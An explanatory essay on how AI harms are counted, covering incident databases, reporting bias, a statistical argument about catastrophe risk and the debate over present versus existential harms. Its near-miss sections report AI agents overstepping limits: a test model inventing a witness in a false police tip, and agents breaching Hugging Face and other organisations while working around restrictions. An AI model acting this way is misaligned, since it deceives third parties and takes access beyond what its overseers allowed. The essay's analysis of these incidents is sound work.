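The best-known record of AI harm is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. It covers harms and near harms that AI systems have caused in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it and give each event a number. By mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 events that the database added from May to July. The largest groups were frauds and impersonations (27) and political influence campaigns (25), followed by false citations and similar errors in legal and official documents (19), and failures of robotaxis, delivery robots and other systems that act in the physical world (18). Only five concerned jobs, hiring, prices or rents.

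The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which does not depend on submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI. An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In early December the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined, some 630 more than three weeks earlier, an increase of about 30 a day.

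The AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lists risks described in published frameworks, whereas the previous two records list events. Its fourth version has over 1,700 coded risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Some of these may never have occurred, and new harms do not in themselves add entries. The same group's AI Incident Tracker does cover events. According to the group's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses language models to classify 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity.

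The two counts of events differ by a factor of more than ten, though both draw heavily on the news. Part of the gap comes from hazards, which the OECD's monitor includes in the same total as actual frauds and crashes. In November it logged a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country would lose about 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and on 2 December it logged a warning by Elon Musk that AI might cause human extinction. Because the total includes predictions like these, it does not measure present harms alone.

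### How events get into the count

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages a case must pass through to enter a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Losses compound across the stages, so if half the cases that reached each stage passed it, one in 64 would end up in the database.

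An event in Philadelphia shows how easily a case can be missed from the start. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The tip went to spam, and no homicide detective saw it.

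Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had the tip in their own records all that time but no reason to connect it with a machine, which only Anthropic could do. If the tip had got past the spam filter, detectives might have looked for a witness who did not exist and blamed a human hoaxer. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also made late discoveries of three intrusions into outside organisations, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Counts of AI harm miss incidents that companies never look for, or find and keep quiet about.

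Even when someone notices an event, it usually gets counted only if a journalist thinks it worth a story. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, warns that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI firms. OpenAI is a private company and so outside the main sample, but it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT may fail more often than its rivals, or it may have more users and attract more press coverage, and we cannot tell which from the count alone.

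Editors' choices also affect which harms the database records. At least 15 of its 148 new events in the summer concerned Kosovo, most of them fake political videos. Atherton says reports about the country's election led him to read its local press and work backwards through earlier cases. Kosovo may have suffered no more harm from AI than countries whose local press the database's editors haven't read.

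The same problem affects trends. Booth (2026), using the database's figures, wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, gives two reasons why such growth is a poor guide to harm. More public attention to AI produces more reports even if harm stays level. But as AI becomes routine, mishaps become less newsworthy and more of them go unreported, and the paper suggests that this second effect is probably much larger. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That would be encouraging if journalists covered AI in proportion to its use, but nobody has shown that they do.

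Incident records capture few slow and diffuse harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours acute and alarming events. A child's gradual dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event for a reporter to cover. The accounting graduate who found no junior posts open is missing for the same reason. The study's incidents also include no child's own account, since every one came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reported only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, although governments have begun to restrict data centres because of the electricity they use.

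Some errors push the count up. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to be counted as separate events. On 2 December 2026 it listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company had agreed to in 2025.

A bigger difficulty is that most totals give every event the same weight. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a college graduation in Arizona where a name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates, and one for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. It also has one entry for scammers' attempt to cheat a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy, and one for a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

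MIT's tracker does try to grade severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for ten types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently graded the same ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final verdicts at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but 0.31 is a low standard to match, and ten incidents are too few for firm conclusions. Still, if two experts reading the same file differ this much, a severity-weighted total of all AI harm is some way off.

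### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts can examine evidence that no journalist sees, so litigation may eventually correct parts of the record. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the complaints allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits are pending. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

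No court has yet found these claims to be true, and some will be hard to prove. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have harmed themselves without it, so a list of such cases does not by itself show that the chatbot made these deaths more common. A court deciding a single case has to ask what that person would have done without the chatbot, and the counterfactual test of harm is especially hard to apply there. The suits could still reveal what the chatbot wrote in a given conversation and what the company knew when it called the product safe.

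The databases treat allegations differently. Titles in the AI Incident Database often include "allegedly" or "reportedly". The OECD's monitor is less careful, and has treated a lawsuit, which shows only that someone has made a claim, as confirmation of harm. When New Mexico sued Elon Musk and his company xAI, claiming that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children, the monitor's automated explanation classed the case as an incident, meaning a harm that has happened. It added that the legal action and the penalties sought "further confirm the recognition of harm".

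### What a clean record is worth

The collections show that AI has already contributed to serious harm, including large-scale fraud and wrongful arrests, and the true amount is very probably higher than the amount recorded. None of them contains a catastrophe, and gaps in reporting matter much less here because the press would hardly have missed one. Companies have released hundreds of AI models, and people who doubt the warnings often point out that no catastrophe has followed.

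Statistics offers a way to say how much reassurance this gives. Suppose that every release carries the same chance *p* of catastrophe, and that releases are independent, like throws of one die. The chance of getting through *n* releases without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the largest *p* for which a clean run would still happen at least 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. After 300 harmless releases, the chance of harm could still be as high as about 1 per cent per release, though it might also be zero. If the chance were 1 per cent, 300 harmless releases in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so the run is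 weak evidence against a danger of that size.

Before the *Challenger* disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at about 12 per cent per flight. That record was consistent with the engineers' estimate of one in 100 and did not support the managers' estimate of one in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 per cent.

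Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is high, and the total risk grows with each release. Lowering the upper limit on that chance to Price's one in ten million would take 30 million harmless releases. A clean record can show that ordinary accidents are rare, as Waymo's does. For very rare disasters there are never enough trials, so people have to rely on understanding how the system could fail.

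This makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because neither assumption holds. Releases are not independent, since companies often build several products on one underlying model and the products share its flaws. If 300 releases were really variations on 30 models, the limit would be 10 per cent per model. A release that has done no harm so far may also do harm later. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable gases, and the new gases seemed safe for more than forty years. In 1974 two chemists worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so its absence from the record is weaker evidence of safety than the absence of smaller disasters.

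The most important assumption is that every release carries the same chance of harm. Waymo's record on city streets is good evidence about its next million miles on those streets, but not about freeways. Similarly, how well AI's record predicts the harm from next year's systems depends on how much they resemble today's.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks, a pace of tenfold growth in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

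Such growth could raise the upper limit that the rule of three gives. Suppose companies made the 300 harmless releases at a steady rate over three years, and the chance of catastrophe per release doubled every 3.6 months along with task length. The early releases then carried almost no danger, so their harmlessness is almost no evidence that today's releases are safe. As evidence, all 300 are worth about 44 releases of today's kind, and the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe from a release today rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. For a release a year from now it is nearly 70 per cent, which is too high to be useful as a limit.

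Nobody knows whether danger grows in proportion to task length. A program that can work alone for 27 hours may not be 27 times as likely to kill someone as one that can work for an hour, and safeguards also improve. Danger might also stay flat for years and then jump when systems pass some threshold. The calculation shows only that the reassurance depends on an assumption about the future that the past record cannot justify.

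The record does count against some past fears. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model, partly because it might be used to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who expected a disaster from the models of 2019 or 2023 was wrong, and ought to be less confident now. But Hubinger's warning was about superintelligence, not present models. People who share his view and people who dismiss it as fantasy would equally expect little harm so far, so the mild record gives no reason to switch from one view to the other. Critics can fairly reply that a claim no present evidence could count against is a weak basis for policy, though the forecast that all will be well has the same defect.

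### Near misses

The rule of three also loses information, because a release that nearly ended in disaster counts the same as one that went smoothly. Engineers in dangerous industries have learned to study near disasters separately.

The most discussed near miss in AI so far happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days and reached internal credentials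 and five customer datasets that seemed to be related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to change their access tokens as a precaution. There is no known harm to the public, although the agents may have reached other data or systems without being detected.

There were other such cases that year. Besides Anthropic's three intrusions, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June, after which the prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator. In late October, agents run by a testing firm tried to break into the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

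Some people take these events as a warning of worse to come, as Anthropic did with its own incidents. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* quotes the company as saying that their impact was limited, but that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish its task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. If that tendency survives in stronger models, they will get around restrictions that today's models cannot. Hugging Face was able to contain this intrusion, but a school or a small hospital might not be able to contain a future one.

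The space shuttle's history supports this reading too. On several flights before the *Challenger* disaster, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Managers gradually took the shuttle's safe returns as proof that the damage was tolerable, until a seal failed on *Challenger*'s last flight and the crew was killed. Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

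On the other reading, the cause was ordinary poor security. Companies have always run badly isolated tests, and human intruders break into other people's systems every day without being seen as a threat to humanity's survival. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were completing a task and had not set out to hack anyone. Dubach stresses that the incident involved a whole system, including the tools, permissions and monitoring around the model. People can fix all of those. The false tip in Philadelphia also fits this account, since one more line in the instructions might have prevented it.

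Both accounts can be partly right. A temporary worker asked to try out random websites would know not to invent a witness statement for a murder inquiry, so better instructions do not remove the worry about the model's judgment. But a failure of judgment does not lead directly to catastrophe. After a near miss at a nuclear plant, engineers can list the remaining barriers that would have prevented a meltdown and estimate the chance that those would have failed too. For AI, there is no agreed list of the steps between a break-in at a software company and a disaster that kills millions, which was Marcus's complaint. Without that list, we can tell from a near miss that one barrier failed, but not how many were left.

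Better figures could help decide between the two readings. Anthropic's three intrusions in more than 141,000 test runs come to about one in 47,000. If the rate kept falling as companies tightened their security and models grew more capable, there would be a strong case that ordinary poor security was to blame. A rate that rose despite better security would support the warning. Comparing rates would require companies to count the same things in the same way and publish even embarrassing results. In 2026 their disclosures followed no common method, and OpenAI named its models only after Hugging Face had gone to the police.

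## Should present harms come first?

Some critics of the AI industry think that even studying near misses concedes too much to people who fear extinction. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They call the all-powerful machine that turns on humanity a fantasy and say the real dangers include wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

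Others who want present harms first are less dismissive. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, would let research on extinction continue, but denies that it belongs among the world's top priorities with pandemics and nuclear war. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. It takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities across most fields, the sole focus. *AI and the falling sky*, by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), asks for a "wide-angle lens" that keeps extinction in view alongside other concerns.

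Putting present harms first can mean ignoring the risk of extinction altogether, or only refusing to let it take all the attention. Some of the reasons people give support the second, more modest position much better than the first.

### Known harms and guessed ones

A wrongful arrest leaves a police record and a person who can describe it, but extinction by AI is a forecast. Richards and colleagues point out that in such a fast-moving field, the unknowns increase the further ahead anyone looks. They compare the demand to prepare for extinction, however unlikely, to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so anyone who accepts this reasoning must put preventing extinction above everything else, whatever the evidence. Müller and Spielkamp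 add that the probabilities come from polls of experts and so reflect personal opinions, unlike the probability of heads, which comes from tossing coins many times.

That is a good reason to distrust the sum, but it doesn't show that the probability is small. Suppose a government can either prevent 500 deaths that are otherwise certain, or remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. Removing the chance prevents 1,000 expected deaths, twice as many. If the chance is really one in a million, removing it prevents only one expected death. The certainty of present harms therefore cannot settle the comparison, which also depends on the odds of the disaster.

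Richards and colleagues do address how likely the danger is. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, and each major step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that most of these chances would come too late, because a system that outdoes people at planning and persuasion could probably manipulate them into giving it what it needs. Richards and colleagues would address that danger by teaching people to resist today's AI-assisted scams. This would help against scammers, but nobody knows whether it would help against a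 far better persuader.

They also argue that researchers who really thought extinction plausible would want to stop all AI research, and that most researchers do not want this. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Bender and Hanna argue more directly for low odds, saying that language models produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason. That part of their case is now harder to defend, since even the Fields medallists who complained about AI companies in September accept that AI can solve major mathematical problems. But the harms they list can occur whether or not AI can reason. For example, a man can lose his flat because of a biased program.

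Asteroids are a useful test of the argument from certainty. Richards and colleagues note that humanity spends relatively little on deflecting them because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. But astronomers know a strike is improbable because governments paid them to look. They have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none is on course to hit us in the next century. Nobody has done a comparable survey of the risks from AI. The comparison therefore supports spending something to learn how likely a danger is, then spending modestly on it if the odds prove low.

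### Who gets hurt

We can also identify the victims of present harms, and many of them were already badly off. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on the patient's race or gender. They also report that in 2018 about 90 per cent of people in Mozambique had no internet access, and the average household there produced no digital data, while an American household could produce a data point every six seconds. Software trained on such records will represent Mozambicans badly or not at all. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw reproduces an argument by Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She says that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to poor and marginalised people do not matter until then.

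This argument combines two ideas, and the weaker one is that the victims can be named. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send plenty of money to help a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation, but few will weep over a report that hospitals will deteriorate, and more patients die, without a new tax. Those patients' deaths are just as real, even though no one can name them in advance. Many victims of present harms are also anonymous, such as applicants who never learn that a program rejected them.

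Disadvantage is a better reason to put present harms first. Many philosophers, including Parfit, think a benefit matters more if the person who gets it is worse off. Preventing a poor person's wrongful arrest may then matter more than preventing a rich person's. But the poor would suffer in a catastrophe too, and often first. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI would probably kill the most people where hospitals are scarce. Concern for the worst off is therefore also a reason to prevent some catastrophes. Whittaker's complaint is still fair against anyone who thinks AI became a serious moral problem only when it threatened everyone.

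Jecker and colleagues have another reply to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They report that the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends this view, concedes that it would direct resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. They argue that people who never exist, because AI has wiped out their would-be ancestors, are not wronged by never having existed. Even if that is right, it leaves out the people alive today. Hubinger's warning was about the next decade, so people can object to the risk of being killed by AI without caring about the far future.

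### Remedies that people can check

Bender and Hanna want policy to rest on research into harms that people can observe. If a police force arrests the wrong man because a program matched his face to a photograph, it can require officers to find independent evidence before acting on a match, and an inspector can count the wrongful arrests a year later. AlgorithmWatch examined language models' safeguards against election misinformation before votes in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can correct a fault like that, and others can repeat the test.

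It is sensible to spend money where it will do visible good, and that can include preventing some catastrophes, because their remedies can be checked too. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI and the falling cost of making DNA could help a small group build a dangerous pathogen. Firms that sell DNA can screen their orders, and an inspector can place a fake order to see if they do. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering argue that new risks usually closely resemble old ones, and that the necessary interventions are closer at hand than either alarmists or their critics suppose. They add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

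A harm is easier to address when we understand how it comes about, whether or not it has already happened. By this standard, the danger from a rogue superintelligence is hard to address, since Hubinger himself says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one. That is a reason to expect less from each pound spent on the problem, but it can also be a reason to fund research, because finding a remedy requires it.

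The appeal to existing remedies has another difficulty. If governments have had these remedies for years and still do not use them, they already have the knowledge they need. The obstacle may be money, resistance from companies, or officials who do not care, and reducing present harms takes political pressure more than research. This is partly why people who want present harms to come first worry so much about losing the public's attention.

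### Who gains from talk of extinction

Müller and Spielkamp think companies find the fear of superintelligence convenient because it won't cost them anything soon. Their profits are safe if superintelligence never arrives or stays under control, and no longer matter if it escapes and kills everyone. Rules about discrimination, by contrast, would cost them money next year. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender made the same complaint to the BBC in May, saying that companies tell people to "look over here" while environmental and labour harms continue. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan likens the industry's leaders to mobsters setting up a protection racket.

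*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, suspects the warnings are "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are meant to restrain. An example would be a licensing scheme that only the largest laboratories could afford.

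The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that the people giving these warnings were already giving them before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, began discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013. People without a company to promote worry too. In a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 per cent or more. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it does not show that the fear is correct or that companies never profit from it.

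Jecker and colleagues define a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement, and they note that this can happen unconsciously, so a person can have one without being dishonest. But the industry also has an interest in playing down catastrophe. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly out of concern for the state's AI companies. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned in 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out present challenges. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who joins Richards in calling extinction a poor priority, is a vice president at Google. If an interest in the outcome discredits Altman when he warns of extinction, it should also discredit Clegg and Agüera y Arcas when they play the warning down. It is fairer to treat all three as having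 an interest in the outcome, and to look for evidence that does not depend on their word.

### Redress

A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg owes her compensation, even if giving the money to asteroid research would prevent more injuries. Philosophers since Aristotle have called this kind of duty corrective justice. A particular wrongdoer owes it to a particular victim, so it holds even when the world has larger problems.

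Bender and Hanna name several groups who could say they are owed a debt. Companies trained their systems on the work of artists and writers without paying them. Poorly paid contractors sort through disturbing material so that chatbots will not reproduce it. Some employers dismiss people from stable jobs, then rehire them at lower rates to correct the machines' mistakes. Gebru wants to hold companies liable under existing laws.

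This argument for present harms depends less on p(doom) than any of the others, since a company owes its victims the same whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a billion. Müller and Spielkamp make the related point that, on a rights-based view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of someone's basic rights. An official therefore may not excuse a wrongful arrest by pointing to a large expected gain for future generations.

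But the duty belongs to those who did the harm. It does not determine what a charity or a research council should fund, and people who might die in a catastrophe have rights as well. The threat of compensation also gives companies good reason to prevent ordinary harms but little extra reason to prevent the largest disasters. At $1 million for each death, ten million deaths would cost $10 trillion, which no AI laboratory could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Those responsible for present harms should redress them without delay, but others have to work on preventing catastrophe.

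### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to think about AI that would make much of this rivalry unnecessary. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes present AI as a normal technology, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and recommends treating it as one. The term includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that acts on its own and might become superintelligent.

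Much of their case concerns how slowly institutions adopt new methods when mistakes have serious consequences. Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use software to predict how people will behave, but most of it relies on decades-old statistical techniques and a small number of factors chosen by hand. A major reason is safety, because simple models are easier to understand. If dangerous uses of AI spread this slowly, society will have time to notice harms and correct them, and ordinary regulation will also be the best protection against worse ones.

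*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that these points about slow adoption are sound but that Narayanan and Kapoor use them to play down AI's impact. The events of summer 2026 suggest that the slow-adoption argument is weakest for harms from AI that someone else runs. No institution had to adopt the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them and Hugging Face only had to be connected to the internet. A court that is slow to adopt AI may avoid buying a bad program, but its network is still exposed to other people's programs.

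In an October 2026 piece on the reaction to Coxon's resignation, Narayanan and Kapoor gave evidence that governments neglect systemic risks, which can spread from one part of society to the rest. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels made specific recommendations for the next one, and governments never carried out most of them. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Insurers are no better prepared for a collapse of computer networks. Lloyd's of London has warned that losses from a cyberattack could greatly exceed what the insurance market can absorb, and it does not cover severe state-backed attacks.

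They think the warnings of extinction are both wrong and counterproductive. They object to treating AI's effect on threats such as biological weapons as a problem to solve by aligning models, because society needs defenses that work whatever tools an attacker uses. They also think the warnings draw the media's attention away from better-founded concerns. Marcus agrees that the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

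Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, the pandemic panels, complicates the case against alarming warnings. The panels gave sober warnings with figures, and governments mostly ignored them. The pair suggest that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before it. If so, calm, accurate warnings have a poor record, and alarming ones would have to do very badly to be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is hard not to sympathise with people who want to make warnings more alarming.

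### Does talk of extinction distract?

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction causes present harms to receive less attention, money or regulation than they otherwise would. Evidence that extinction gets a lot of attention, or that present harms get too little, isn't enough to show this.

Richards and colleagues explain most clearly how giving priority to extinction may weaken the response to known harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what matters. They also claim that giving priority to known harms does not weaken the response to extinction risk. But if attention is limited, an hour spent on biased lending is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their claim holds only if work on present harms also reduces the long-term danger, which they believe but others dispute. Their argument is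 stronger where the remedies conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous one out of circulation, but it could also make AI systems harder to inspect and strengthen the largest companies.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reconstruct the hypothesis as a chain of effects. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase investment and hype, let executives dominate policy, let companies steer debate towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist yet. For each step, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention or resources away from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT had just appeared, and its success probably explains both the investment and the fear of extinction.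 They conclude that the hypothesis is largely unsupported, but allow that some trade-offs may exist.

#### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test so far. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Some participants read five headlines with opening sentences about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

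As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Under the distraction hypothesis, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. Those ratings changed as follows.

| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
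| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

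P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some striking differences by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi, who registered 69 hypotheses, also report a P adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a P below 0.05 counts as significant.

Six of the seven changes are upward. The exception fits the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. The fall was nearly half a point out of ten, with an adjusted P of 0.051, which is too close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 to dismiss. Study 3 looked for the same effect among 4,800 people and found a small change in the other direction, so chance is the likelier explanation. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because its participants were all American and each rated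 every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi's results section says something close to "no consistent evidence of distraction", which is more accurate than their title.

The ratings also leave out much of what critics fear. Someone filling in a questionnaire can give extinction and biased hiring eight out of ten each, but an editor with one reporter, or a senator with time for one bill, has to choose. The participants saw the headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group does not show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests. The experiment counts against the idea that fear of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms, but other evidence is needed to tell whether that fear affects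 budgets, laws and news coverage.

#### Money, laws and news

Some evidence of that kind exists for 2023, when the letters on pausing AI and on extinction appeared. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis from late that year by someone who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about catastrophe. Funding for groups concerned with present harms seems to have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

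Policymakers also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. By contrast, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month were on subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes could deal with bias and misinformation better than the summit could. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the bill on catastrophe.

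The analysis also compared Google searches. Rising interest in extinction was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that the unmeasured influences on each topic are unrelated to one another, which is unrealistic.

This evidence covers less than a year, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a slow shift of money would not show up. We also can't tell from it how much the groups would have received without the warnings. It makes an immediate collapse of support implausible, but we can infer little from it about the years since. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the change of government explains that better than the warnings about extinction do.

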